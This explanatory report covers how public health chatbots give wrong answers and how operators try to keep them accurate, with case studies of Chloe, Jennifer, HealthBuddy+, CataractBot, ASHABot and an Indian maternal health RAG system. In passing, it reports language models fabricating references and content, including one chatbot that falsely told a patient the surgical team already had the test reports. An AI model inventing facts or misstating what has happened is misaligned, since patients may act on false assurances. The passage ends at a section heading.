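# Keeping AI Chatbots for Public Health Information Accurate

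## What public health chatbots do and how their answers go wrong

A public health chatbot gives health information to the general public. A person types a question on a website, in an app or through a messaging service such as WhatsApp, and the chatbot replies in ordinary language. The operator is the organization, such as a health ministry, charity, hospital or company, that offers the chatbot under its own name and is responsible for its content. Tools that help doctors and nurses with their work are a separate subject.

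Many health agencies adopted chatbots during the COVID-19 pandemic, when their telephone lines could not keep up. Quebec's health line received 16,840 calls on 11 March 2020, compared with about 6,000 on a typical day, according to the article *Chloe for COVID-19*. Lim, Custodio and colleagues (2024) reviewed 56 studies from roughly the first two years of the pandemic in *General Characteristics and Design Taxonomy of Chatbots for COVID-19*. According to *The Role of AI-Based Chatbots in Public Health Emergencies* (2025), the chatbots were usually used to answer questions about symptoms and prevention, direct people to services, and correct misinformation (false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to mislead).

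### One question in three kinds of chatbot

Suppose a pregnant woman writes "headache and blurry vision" to a chatbot. Most headaches in pregnancy are harmless, but a severe one with disturbed vision can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a disorder of high blood pressure that endangers mother and baby. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain et al., 2026) describes a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in India. Its safety policy treats severe headache with vision changes as a crisis during pregnancy and as a matter for same-day care after the birth. The woman's message leaves out how severe the headache is and whether she is still pregnant. Real messages often omit such details. *Script Gap* (2025) tests how well models sort maternal health messages in Indian languages. One of its three labels is "insufficient information", and its instructions favour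 "emergency" in doubtful cases.

Any chatbot must recognise what a user's message is about, find suitable content and reply. When its confidence is low, it must fall back on something safe, such as a follow-up question or a referral to a person.

A rule-based chatbot follows written rules and replies only with prewritten text. The rules usually form a decision tree, in which each choice the user makes leads to the next message. The Indian platform worked this way before the new system. It sent women weekly messages about their pregnancy, with a scripted tree for follow-up information. Women were also invited to type their own questions, but the platform could not answer anything outside the tree, and the team kept 781 such questions for later development. The woman in the example would get no useful reply unless the tree had a branch for her symptoms.

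A hybrid design uses fixed rules for some messages and machine learning for others. *Local transplantation, adaptation, and creation of AI models for public health policy* reports that public health chatbots typically add many hand-written rules to a language-processing model. In the new Indian system, one rule applies when a message contains "severe headache" followed by "vision". The woman wrote only "headache", so the rule doesn't apply, and a second component compares the meaning of her message with a list of emergency descriptions. If the match is close enough, the system sends her an instruction to seek care, which experts wrote beforehand.

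If it is not, her message goes to a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and composes new sentences in reply to a question. The Indian system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first finds passages in a chosen library and the model then writes its answer from them. For pre-eclampsia, the warning signs may be in one part of the guidelines and the advice on when to seek care in another, so a good answer needs several passages. The model can still refer her to care at this stage if the passages or her message indicate that she needs it.

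### Seven ways for an answer to fail

The same short message can go wrong at any of these steps, and some of the failures produce no false statements. The table shows what the woman might receive in each case and whether a fact check would find the problem. Here, a fact check means that someone tests each statement in the answer against a reference.

| Failure | What the woman might receive | Would a fact check of the text find it? |
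|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A made-up blood pressure limit below which headaches are harmless | Yes, if the checker looks up the limit |
| Outdated advice | A rule for seeking care that the health ministry has since replaced | Only if the checker uses the current guidance |
| Missing qualifier | "Headaches are common in pregnancy", without the exception for disturbed vision | Usually not: the sentence is true |
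| Emergency not recognised | Sensible tips on rest and drinking water | No |
| Wrong prepared answer chosen | An approved text about tired eyes | No: experts have already passed the text |
| Faulty source | An exact rendering of a mistaken leaflet | Not if the leaflet is the reference |
| Right answer misunderstood | A correct instruction in words or a language she cannot follow | No: the text is right |

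Much of the early attention to LLMs focused on invented facts. *The Role of AI-Based Chatbots in Public Health Emergencies* cites a test in which GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, wrote 50 short literature reviews on Chagas disease and produced references with major fabrications in 86.7% of cases. GPT-3.5 is too old for that rate to be a guide to 2026 models. Newer models can still make this kind of error, but a careful reader with a reference book can catch it.

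When advice is outdated or a source is faulty, whether an answer passes a check depends on what it is checked against. An answer is faithful if it says only what the supplied documents say, and correct if it is true and suits the person asking, regardless of the documents. An accurate summary of a withdrawn leaflet is faithful but incorrect, and a checker who compares it with that leaflet will pass it.

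Missing information caused the two worst answers in the Indian evaluation. Three medical professionals rated 59 answers that the model had composed and found serious correctness problems in two. In one, the chatbot treated slow fetal growth as possibly normal and did not stress that a clinician should examine the woman. In the other, it gave reassurance that was correct only for a certain week of pregnancy, although the user had not said which week she was in. The experts classed neither case as a safety problem, and two cases are far too few to estimate a rate. The second answer might have been right for another woman, so a reader who sees only the answer could approve it.

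Jha and colleagues argue that unsafe outcomes often come from choosing the wrong kind of response to an uncertain message rather than from wrong medical facts. Their tests give this some support. On 150 test questions, the system missed 12 of 90 emergencies. Ten of the missed cases needed same-day care and two needed immediate care. Among the 781 real questions, it chose a prepared text 17 times, and experts judged two of those choices wrong. In one, it fell back on refusing to answer a vague description of pain that might have been a crisis. The prepared emergency texts were also only in English at that point, so a woman who wrote in Hindi or Assamese could receive the right instruction and be unable to read it. The team concluded that it needed versions in each language.

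*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of 286 studies, found that most of the evidence consists of ratings of chatbot output and that few studies follow what people do after reading it. *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* cites a review in which 88% of studies reported incorrect or incomplete output from LLMs and nearly half reported unsafe output. The 88% figure does not measure how often users get a wrong answer, because a study counts towards it whether it found one poor answer or a hundred.

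### When the wrong answer carries an official name

A false health claim can do more damage on an operator's own portal, the site or app that runs under its name, than elsewhere on the internet, because people trust the institution. Research on risk communication, summarised in *The Role of AI-Based Chatbots in Public Health Emergencies*, finds that people more readily accept and act on messages from a communicator they trust. Health agencies rely on this trust when they urge vaccination or handwashing, but it also makes people more likely to believe and act on an agency's mistakes. An LLM's style may add to the effect. Users may treat confident, personalised replies as clinical advice even where the provider says it gives none, according to *Emerging shadow health systems*, an article on European regulation.

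A mistake in a prepared answer also reaches everyone who asks that question until somebody changes it, whereas a mistaken forum post misleads only the people who happen to read it. The Indian platform alone gains between 1,500 and 3,000 new users a month. One correction reaches every later user, but somebody must first notice the error. That is less likely on an official portal, because the health agency's site is where people might otherwise check a claim they doubted.

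These concerns matter most for people with few other sources of advice. In *AI chatbots and (mis)information in public health*, Meyrowitsch, Jensen and colleagues (2023) warned that chatbots can spread false health information that is hard to recognise, and that this could widen the health gap between the Global North and the Global South. They called for partnerships with health organisations and fact-checkers to validate content, user education, openness about how companies train their models, and legal liability. The article is an opinion piece from the time of GPT-3.5 and contains no measurements, and they acknowledged that nobody could yet say how far chatbots would amplify misinformation. They also worried that organised groups might feed falsehoods into ChatGPT through ordinary conversations. They based this partly on ChatGPT's own statement that one user's corrections would change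 its answers to others, but a model's account of its own training is poor evidence. Their point about unequal exposure is better supported. Many users of the Indian platform have limited health literacy and face obstacles to seeing a clinician, such as cost and travel time, so they are less likely to get a second opinion after a wrong answer.

### How many people ask, and how many check

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. In the survey, 34% of adults said they use AI chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. Some 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The detailed results show that 51% of adults use AI chatbots for any purpose, and they give the survey's margin of error as 1.8 percentage points (Pew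 Research Center, 2026).

In a May 2026 poll of 2,480 adults by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), 29% said they use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In the same poll, 44% were not confident that they could tell true from false health information in a chatbot's answer. All these surveys asked about AI chatbots in general, with ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, so they measure general chatbot use for health questions rather than use of any agency's portal.

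Only 5% of the health users in Kikuchi and colleagues' survey called the information unhelpful. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because people who ask a question usually don't know the right answer and so can't easily recognize a wrong one.

What people do with an answer is harder to establish. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of members of Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online studies. Of the 297 respondents analysed, 63 had used an LLM chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 19.4% had cross-checked what the chatbot told them and 48.4% had followed its advice. The corresponding figures for search engines were 49.5% and 63.2%.

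Only 12 chatbot users cross-checked the advice and 30 followed it, so the true shares could plausibly lie anywhere from about 11% to 31% for checking and from about 36% to 61% for following. The respondents were volunteers comfortable with technology, all had English as a primary language, and they reported their own behaviour from memory. Yun and Bickmore read the two low rates as a sign of caution, which fits the lower rate of following advice but hardly the lower rate of checking it. At least 18 people acted on advice they had not verified, even if all 12 who checked it also followed it.

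A larger survey is somewhat more reassuring. KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. Of those who had used AI for physical health advice, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about mental health. They may not have checked the AI's answer with the provider, though, and a woman with signs of pre-eclampsia who waits to see a doctor may get care too late.

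People who build and study these chatbots disagree about how to keep the answers accurate. Some want experts to approve every answer before any user sees it. Others would let a model write answers, but only from vetted documents and with fixed rules for emergencies. A third group would use the strongest general model available and test it thoroughly. They differ on whether basing an answer on official documents makes it correct, whether checks and user feedback find the errors that matter, and whether people understand what they read and act on it safely. They also differ on what should happen when the operator or its official source caused the error.

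## The case for having experts approve every answer

The strictest of the three views is that a qualified person should approve every sentence before it reaches the public. Health agencies already work this way when they print a leaflet. Someone with the right training reads the text, signs it off and takes responsibility for it. A chatbot can reach far more people than a leaflet under the same official name, so supporters see no reason to hold it to a lower standard.

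If a chatbot replies only with vetted content, meaning text that named experts have reviewed and approved for it, the operator can read everything it might send before anyone asks a question. When a sentence turns out to be wrong, the operator can trace who approved it and on what evidence. If a model composes new sentences, the operator can't read every possible reply in advance. Testing can't replace that review, because testers can try thousands of questions and still miss one that leads the model to invent a dose.

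Supporters also point to accountability. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) point out that licensed practitioners, not AI systems, are accountable for medical guidance. They conclude that doctors should stay involved in every answer a large language model generates, even though the doctors in their study found most of the drafts accurate.

Experts can approve a library of answers in advance for the chatbot to choose from, though this limits what it can talk about. Alternatively, they can approve each answer after the question arrives, which limits how quickly and how often the chatbot can reply.

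### Matching a question to an approved answer

Once there is a library of approved answers, the software only has to choose the one that fits the user's message. Developers call what the user wants to know the "intent", and they call this step "intent matching". For example, one answer about surfaces could serve both "How long does it take for coronavirus to vanish from doorknobs?" and "Can I catch it from a parcel?", even though the questions share few words.

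Chloe, a chatbot that the Canadian virtual-care company Dialogue launched in March 2020, is a well-documented example. As *Chloe for COVID-19* explains, the team collected about 4,000 questions and used software to turn each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Questions with similar meanings had similar embeddings, which an algorithm sorted into 40 groups. The average of the embeddings in a group was its centre. Chloe converted each new question in the same way and returned the answer for the group with the nearest centre. If no centre was close enough, Chloe offered a link to a page of frequently asked questions instead of an answer and asked whether the user had another question.

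That cut-off is a confidence threshold, and somebody has to choose it. Suppose ten people each send a chatbot a message, and the software scores its best match for each message between 0 and 1. The chatbot replies only when the score reaches the threshold. Six of the matches are right, with scores of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.77, 0.71 and 0.58. Four are wrong, with scores of 0.82, 0.64, 0.45 and 0.30.

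| Threshold | Right answers sent | Wrong answers sent | People who get the fallback | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

In this example, raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.50 blocks only wrong matches. Raising it to 0.70 blocks one more wrong answer but also a right one. At 0.85, no wrong answers get through, but seven out of ten people get only the fallback. No threshold can block every wrong match and keep every right one, because one wrong match scored higher than three right ones.

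The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake can do. A wrong match about clinic opening hours is a nuisance, but one about a possible sign of pre-eclampsia, such as a headache, can be dangerous. An operator therefore has good reason to require more confidence before sending a reassuring text about headaches than before sending an address.

Chloe's developers later replaced the distance measure with BERT, a language model that ranked the questions in trusted sources by their relevance to the user's question. They added a separate detector for questions that those sources couldn't answer. This final version gave the correct answer 82% of the time in English and 71% in French, and the detector's accuracy was 90% in English and 71% in French. The team attributed the gap to the language model, which performed better in English. French speakers got worse service even though the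 team followed the same process in both languages. The figures date from 2020 and are a poor guide to the matching software of 2026, but wrong matches still occur, as the tests of the Indian maternal health system showed.

### What it takes to write and maintain a library

*Powering an AI Chatbot with Expert Sourcing to Support Credible Health Information Access* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes Jennifer, a COVID-19 chatbot that went online in March 2020 and relied on volunteers. The team recruited 159 scientists and other professionals from 141 institutions to work in four roles. Curators with verified expertise researched a question and wrote an answer with supporting evidence. Helpers checked the answer, simplified its wording and wrote other ways of asking the question, so that the chatbot could better match users' questions to answers. Testers put the question to a private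 copy of the chatbot in several wordings to see whether the new answer came up. Administrators coordinated the work and checked every question-and-answer pair twice, first for scientific validity and then for clear and natural language. No administrator could do both checks on the same pair, and at least one trusted medical expert had to verify each answer.

The administrators also sent the curators the questions that Jennifer had failed to answer, so the library grew to reflect what people were asking. After six months it held more than 10,000 pairs. Over the same period users asked 2,982 questions, and Jennifer answered 76% of them. This left roughly 700 unanswered, even though the team had produced more than three pairs for every question asked. Some pairs probably differed only in their wording or in the place they gave case numbers for, so the ratio exaggerates the effort. The 76% counts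 every answer Jennifer gave, and nobody reported how many of them fitted the question.

An experiment in early 2021 gives better evidence that the library was useful. Xiao and colleagues asked 77 online workers to answer difficult multiple-choice questions about COVID-19, five with Jennifer's help and five with a search engine of their choice. Participants got 69% right with Jennifer and 52% with a search engine. In a separate pilot, people who relied on their own knowledge got about 20% of these questions right. The comparison between the two tools is fair in that the researchers chose the questions without regard to Jennifer's library, and each person used both tools in random order. Participants still got nearly a third of the answers wrong with Jennifer, despite all the checking behind its text, and 15 commented that the chatbot didn't fully understand them. The experiment also predates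 ChatGPT, so it can't show whether an approved library works better than a modern language model.

Chloe had a paid team instead of volunteers. A program collected new information from sources the medical staff had chosen, every hour at the peak of the first wave and every four hours later. Staff reviewed questions that had no match and added them to the training set, and about ten colleagues tried out each major update. The developers acknowledge that they didn't have time to properly evaluate what Chloe did for its users.

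In May 2020, the World Health Organization's European office and the children's agency UNICEF launched HealthBuddy+, a chatbot whose library of answers had to work in many countries. The library grew from about 20 questions and answers to more than 200 in a year and a half. Rambaud, van Woerden and colleagues (2023), who worked on the project, report in *Building a Chatbot in a Pandemic* that translation into 16 languages became a bottleneck. A commercial service translated quickly and cheaply, but staff in each country had to check the technical terms before publication. At first some countries also arranged their own translations, and the regional team struggled to track which version was current. Staff in the country offices reported new rumours and missing topics at monthly meetings, and they could download their users' questions without names. Staff in Bulgaria used these questions to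 prepare television interviews and webinars.

By January 2023 HealthBuddy+ had reached about 4.5 million users across its channels, serving them all with a couple of hundred approved answers. Rambaud and colleagues give no figures for accuracy. They report that the chatbot received many questions at first and fewer later, and they attribute the decline to its growing intelligence, but waning interest in the pandemic would have had the same effect.

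### Approving each answer as it is written

Live approval keeps the expert's signature but lets people ask about anything. The best-studied example is CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot for cataract patients and their relatives at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore. Ramjee, Sachdeva and colleagues (2024), in *CataractBot*, describe its cycle as follows:

1. A patient asks a question. The software finds three relevant passages in a library that hospital staff have compiled, and the model GPT-4 drafts an answer from them.
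2. The patient receives the draft within seconds, with a question mark to show that nobody has checked it yet.
3. The patient's own surgeon receives the question and the draft, and taps "yes" or "no" to say whether the answer is accurate and complete. Practical questions, such as those about insurance, go to a patient coordinator. After three hours without a response, a second expert gets the question as well.
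4. A "yes" replaces the question mark with a green tick. After a "no", the patient sees a red cross and waits while the surgeon types a correction, which can be a rough note. GPT-4 merges the note with the draft and sends the result with a green tick.
5. Each evening a senior surgeon reviews the corrected answers and decides which of them apply to patients in general. Those enter the library overnight, so that the next draft on the same subject should need no correction.

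Patients valued the tick. In the pilot study of 49 patients and relatives, one relative said they trusted an answer only when the tick appeared. Yet the cycle breaks the strict rule twice. Patients can read and act on the draft before anyone has approved it, and after a correction the merged text goes out before any doctor has checked it. Ramjee and colleagues accepted the early draft because hospital staff expected patients to phone repeatedly or search the internet if they had to wait. For high-risk subjects such as cancer treatment, they suggest a chatbot might send only verified answers.

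To test the merging step, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, checked 60 randomly chosen corrections and found that GPT-4 had incorporated all of them properly. With a sample this small, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%.

The main study followed 318 patients and relatives for 24 weeks. They sent 1,992 messages, and the chatbot passed 1,797 draft answers to five doctors and two coordinators. These experts approved 76% of the drafts, rejected 18%, and redirected most of the rest to a colleague. An expert's verdict took 160 minutes on average. Close to half of the rejected drafts were "I don't know" replies rather than false statements, and the expert then supplied the missing answer. The chatbot invented content in only five cases, once assuring a patient without any basis that the surgical team already had the test reports.

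The library seems to have improved the drafts. Experts approved 66% of them in the first four weeks and 85% in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues credit the added corrections, which is plausible, since "I don't know" replies also became rarer. But the study had no comparison group, and approvals would also have risen if busy doctors had become less strict. One doctor in the earlier pilot thought the answers had improved and reported "mostly just saying yes", which fits both explanations.

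A second Indian project, ASHABot, tried to save labour by consulting experts only when the chatbot had no answer. Its users are community health workers, known as ASHAs, who visit households in rural Rajasthan, rather than the general public. The chatbot answers from a library of government training manuals and similar documents. When it finds no answer there, it forwards the question to several nurse-midwives. Once at least three agree, it combines their replies into a consensus answer and sends it to the health worker. Doctors decide what enters the library.

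*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) followed 20 health workers and 15 nurse-midwives for 107 days. The chatbot forwarded 264 questions to the nurse-midwives and sent them 6,915 requests for help, about 26 per question. The nurse-midwives agreed to look at a question 1,491 times, but only 19 questions reached a consensus. Those 19 answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the health workers had usually found an answer elsewhere.

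Interviews explained much of this. The nurse-midwives were not paid for the work, some found the questions too basic, and several feared that a wrong or missing answer on record would count against them. They also lacked details they would have asked for in person. One declined to say how long a pregnant woman can safely walk, because the answer depends on whether the pregnancy is high-risk. The design also skips approval for most of what the chatbot sends, since 84% of clinical questions got an automatic answer that no nurse-midwife saw.

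Both projects used GPT-4, a model from 2023, so their correction rates are a poor guide to how often experts would correct drafts from a 2026 model. The delays are more likely to persist with a newer model, because the reviewers are also busy performing surgery or serving villages.

### The hours behind live approval

CataractBot's seven experts together received about 11 draft answers a day. A national service might face a thousand times as many. The rush of calls to Quebec's health line in March 2020 showed that 10,000 questions a day is a realistic load for an emergency. At two minutes each, reviewing the answers would take experts about 333 hours a day. If a reviewer can concentrate for six hours of a shift, the operator needs 56 reviewers on duty each day and nearly 80 on the payroll to cover a seven-day week, before allowing for holidays or sick leave.

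The result depends heavily on the assumed two minutes per answer. One CataractBot doctor estimated 15 to 20 seconds. Sharma and colleagues timed nine eye surgeons as they answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a draft from GPT-4o. Writing an answer from scratch took 52 seconds on average, and editing a draft took 28. At 28 seconds each, reviewing 10,000 answers a day would take 78 hours of work, or 13 reviewers.

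Most of the time saved came from the roughly three-quarters of drafts that the surgeons left unchanged. Editing a draft took them 50 seconds, about as long as writing the answer themselves. The surgeons were also answering routine questions in their own field, whereas reviewers for a general health service would often have to look things up. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) cites three earlier evaluations of AI-drafted replies to patients, which suggest that clinicians saved very little time.

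Approving answers in advance takes far less expert time than live approval, because the work grows with the size of the library rather than the number of users. A library like HealthBuddy+'s, with 200 answers in 16 languages, contains 3,200 texts. Experts who spent two minutes on each text every fortnight would need about 107 hours. At the same pace, live approval of 10,000 questions a day would take about 4,670 hours a fortnight. Careful checking against current guidance takes longer than two minutes, but even at half an hour per text, the library would need only about a third of those 4,670 hours.

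### Where approval falls short

An inexpensive library has narrow coverage. CataractBot said "I don't know" to 9% of medical questions and 23% of practical ones, often because the answer depended on the patient's own records. Defenders reply that leaving a question unanswered is safer than improvising, since the user knows that the question is still open. That is true when the user has someone to phone, but in the CataractBot pilot, people who got no answer turned to Google, friends and family, sources that no expert had approved.

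The California Department of Public Health gave its COVID-19 chatbot programmed answers to frequent questions but chose to let it attempt others too. GovTech's *California's Chatbot Joins Fight Against COVID-19 Misinformation* quotes a spokeswoman as saying that it tried to answer these "to the best of its ability". Under a strict approval rule, it would have had to decline them.

A more promising reply is to steer people towards questions that have approved answers. Users seem willing to follow suggestions, as 59% of messages to ASHABot and 37% of those to CataractBot were taps on a suggested question. If every suggestion came from the library, each tap would lead directly to the approved answer, with no matching step to go wrong. CataractBot's suggestions were generated by a language model without using the library, and eight of them led to "I don't know" in the pilot.

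Wrong matches remain the weak point for typed questions, because expert review of the answers doesn't prevent them. Chloe always displayed the matched question with its answer, so someone who asked about pets and received a text about surfaces could see the mistake. When Jennifer had no confident match, it listed similar questions and let the user pick one or none. Both remedies work best when the mismatch is obvious. The pregnant woman with a headache and blurry vision might well accept a text headed "Tired eyes and headaches", since she doesn't know that her symptoms could mean something else. An operator that takes expert approval seriously therefore has to test the matching as thoroughly as the wording. Jennifer's testers found this exhausting, because each new question-and-answer pair could interfere with any of the thousands already there.

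Approved answers also go out of date. Jennifer's volunteers called keeping up with new findings their biggest challenge, and one said it was impossible to follow everything. Most were active in the first three months, but their involvement declined as the amount of text to maintain grew. One administrator spent about 20 hours a week on coordination through the spring of 2020. Chloe's developers stopped updating it regularly once official tools with similar features existed. California's programmed answers changed about every two weeks, which is slow when rules on isolation or testing can change overnight.

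Defenders can reply that a library at least makes old text easy to find. An operator can give every answer an expiry date, after which the chatbot withholds it until an expert renews it. Users then get no answer instead of an outdated one, which is usually less harmful. The chatbot can take figures that change daily straight from an official database. Jennifer's team did this with case numbers, approving a sentence template and a data source instead of each finished sentence.

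With live approval, the text is new each time, but the reviewers may be slow. A relative in the CataractBot pilot pointed out that a reply about eye drops due every two hours is useless if it takes longer than two hours to arrive. A woman with signs of pre-eclampsia can't wait 160 minutes either, so any service with live approval still needs emergency messages that experts have approved in advance. Delays also build up: if 10,000 questions arrive each day and the staff can review 9,000, 7,000 people are waiting after a week. CataractBot's experts never dealt with a quarter of the practical questions, most of which came in a rush on the day before surgery.

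Sharma and colleagues propose that nurses or patient counsellors check routine answers and pass only risky or unclear ones to doctors. Sachdeva and colleagues would let the chatbot reuse answers that experts have approved repeatedly. Live approval would then gradually build a library of answers, and experts would spend their time on new questions. An operator could also review only a sample of answers, but then most answers would reach the public without approval.

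Reviewers who keep up with the queue may still miss things. The surgeons in Sharma and colleagues' study admitted they often let a draft stand if it was "not completely wrong". One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair in the bath, but approved a draft that said one week. Another felt the drafts were changing how the doctors thought. Psychologists call this tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion automation bias. Better models could make it worse, because after approving a hundred good drafts in a row, a reviewer has little reason to read the next one closely.

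Even so, the same study supports the use of drafts, because it suggests that an expert with a draft does better than an expert alone. Other doctors rated all the answers without knowing how each one was written. They gave a rating of "harmful" 14 times to answers that surgeons had written from scratch, 7 times to answers based on drafts that surgeons could edit directly, and 5 times to answers based on drafts that surgeons could change by giving the model instructions. The last two figures include the many drafts that surgeons approved unchanged. Surgeons who wrote unaided were brief and left things out. One told patients that they could resume their daily activities after the operation and mentioned no exceptions. The surgeons also caught real errors in the drafts, including a claim that cataract surgery involves no needle in the eye. The study included only nine surgeons from one hospital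 group, so it can't establish how large the difference is.

Approval is only as good as the expert's knowledge and attention. In the CataractBot pilot, the senior surgeon approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and three people received it before anyone noticed. In the larger study, one doctor approved the advice that patients could wash their hair after 10 days, and another corrected it to two weeks. Both versions went into the library, and the chatbot then gave different patients different expert-approved answers. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest a separate part of the library for each doctor's preferences. That suits a hospital, where each patient has a surgeon, but a public service has to settle on one answer. An operator must also make sure nobody alters the system after experts approve it, as happened with the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa.

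Recent work still supports human review, at least for replies to individual patients. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) tested draft replies to 51 messages from radiotherapy patients. Clinicians preferred drafts from two hospital-run systems to drafts from the records company Epic, but the clinicians disagreed in their ratings and had occasional concerns about the clinical recommendations. The study concludes that a person must review each reply before it goes out. It covers cancer care for known patients, where a mistake can do more harm than one in a general answer about handwashing and where a clinician already handles every message.

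*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes an alternative for services too large to have experts approve every answer. In its design for mental health chatbots, clinicians write and finalise the safety rules, a program proves that the rules don't contradict one another, and the chatbot applies them during each conversation. The clinicians' work therefore doesn't grow with the number of questions. However, they approve only limits on the answers, and a model writes the answers themselves.

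## The case for letting a model write from vetted documents behind fixed rules

Supporters of a middle course accept that experts can't approve every answer, so they ask experts to approve the source documents and the emergency rules instead. Software screens each message for signs of danger and sends a reply that experts wrote in advance if it finds any. A large language model answers the remaining questions using only the approved documents.

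This division suits the questions people ask. Everyday questions about food, sleep or back pain vary widely, and a model can handle wordings that nobody anticipated. Replies to emergencies need to vary far less, because the right advice is nearly always to get care at once, and having a model write a new reply adds little except the chance of a mistake. As with a library of approved answers, the experts' workload doesn't grow with the number of users.

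The maternal health chatbot that Jha and colleagues built for India follows this design. Carnegie Mellon University developed it with Nivi, the company behind the WhatsApp service askNivi, and with the Population Council Institute and the Sitaram Bhartia Institute, a hospital and research centre in New Delhi. The chatbot is meant to answer everyday questions and send women with possible complications to a clinic or hospital, and it doesn't diagnose or prescribe.

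### Screening each message for danger

The software first identifies whether a message concerns a pregnancy, a woman who has recently given birth or a newborn, because the same symptom can need a different response at each stage. A fever of 102°F (38.9°C) calls for same-day care in a pregnant woman but for emergency care in a baby a few days old. The software searches for phrases such as "weeks pregnant", "due date" or "since delivery". If the platform has the woman's stage on record, the record takes precedence over these phrases.

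When neither the message nor the record gives a stage, the software applies the rules for pregnancy. This works well for a woman who writes "headache and blurry vision", since the policy rates a severe headache with vision changes as more urgent during pregnancy than after birth. But a mother who writes "fever since last night" about her newborn would get the milder rule meant for pregnant women.

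The next step is triage, the sorting of messages by urgency. One set of rules flags wording that suggests an immediate emergency: suicidal thoughts, domestic violence, heavy bleeding, seizures, chest pain or breathlessness, and signs of dangerously high blood pressure. Another set covers problems that need same-day care, such as an infected wound or a baby that moves less than usual in the womb.

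The rules match exact wording, so the one for pre-eclampsia does not match "blurred vision and a severe headache" because the words come in the wrong order. To prevent false alarms from phrases such as "no heavy bleeding", the software ignores a match if a word such as "no" or "without" appears in the 50 characters before it. It would also ignore the danger signs in "no fever but severe headache and blurry vision".

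The software then checks such messages again by comparing meaning. It translates each message into English and scores its similarity to 22 descriptions of emergencies. A score of at least 0.50 counts as an immediate emergency, and a score from 0.30 to just below 0.50 counts as a same-day problem. No language model judges the urgency at this point, so developers can trace each decision to a rule or a score.

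The woman then receives the prepared text for her situation. For suicidal thoughts she gets crisis line numbers, and for violence at home she gets a helpline. For a medical emergency she gets an instruction to seek care immediately and an explanation that the chatbot can't advise on emergencies. A same-day message may also include a short piece of information from the library.

### Finding the right passages

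If triage finds no danger, the software runs two searches at once on a library of World Health Organization material and guidelines for Indian health workers and patients. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. It works well for exact medical terms but can miss a passage on "visual disturbance" when a woman writes that everything looks fuzzy. Search by meaning compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that Chloe used to match questions. It handles paraphrases and mixed languages better but may return a passage on the right subject that lacks the detail needed to answer the question.

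Combined search merges the two lists with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion. Each passage gets a score based only on its position in each list:

score = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + meaning rank)

Suppose the library has three passages that might answer "headache and blurry vision", and the two searches rank them differently.

| Passage | Keyword rank | Meaning rank | Calculation | Score |
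|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs of pre-eclampsia | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 | 0.03252 |
| Common headaches in pregnancy | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 | 0.03227 |
| Resting tired eyes | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 | 0.03200 |

The passage on pre-eclampsia comes first, although keyword search alone would have ranked the reassuring passage on common headaches above it. The constant 60 prevents one high ranking from deciding the result. A passage that ranks 15th on both lists scores 0.0267, while one that ranks first on one list and is missing from the other scores 0.0164.

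*An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (2022) found that this formula beat either kind of search alone on most of the datasets it covered. A weighted sum of the two searches' own scores can do better still if somebody tunes the weights. The formula also ignores how well a passage matches, so some passage always comes first, even if the library contains nothing useful. A later step therefore has to detect when there is no answer.

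Before that, another model, called a reranker, reads the question alongside each passage and reorders the passages. The top seven go to the language model. Jha and colleagues compared a general reranker with MedCPT, which its developers trained on searches of the medical literature. They tested both on 100 questions that a language model had written to require several passages each, 6.5 on average.

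Keyword search placed 18% of the needed passages in its top five, search by meaning 24%, and combined search 29%. The general reranker raised this to 34%, while MedCPT left it at 29%. The team still chose MedCPT because on real questions it more often moved danger signs to the top, and an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers against written criteria, graded the resulting answers higher.

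Even so, the search misses much of the needed material. With MedCPT, the top five passages contained 29% of it and the top ten contained 43%, so the seven that reach the model must contain a share in between. For between 12% and 26% of the questions, none of the seven bore directly on the answer. The questions were deliberately demanding, and real ones may need fewer passages. But a model that may use only the passages it receives will sometimes have to say that it doesn't know or answer from incomplete evidence.

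### What the model may write

GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, receives the question, the seven passages and a list of instructions. It must answer only from the passages and say when they are insufficient. It may not recommend a brand of medicine or a prescription, or help anyone find out the sex of a fetus. It must reply in the language or mixture of languages the woman used.

The model must also begin its output by labeling the case as an emergency, a same-day problem or neither. The software reads this label before the woman sees anything. If the label indicates danger, the software discards the rest of the output and sends the prepared text. The model can flag a danger that the rules missed, but it can't write the emergency advice itself.

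The model is only instructed to stay within the passages. Software can make sure that a woman gets the approved emergency text word for word, but it has no comparable way to stop the model from adding a sentence from its general knowledge. The system also doesn't check each statement against the passages before sending the answer.

### How many emergencies the screening finds

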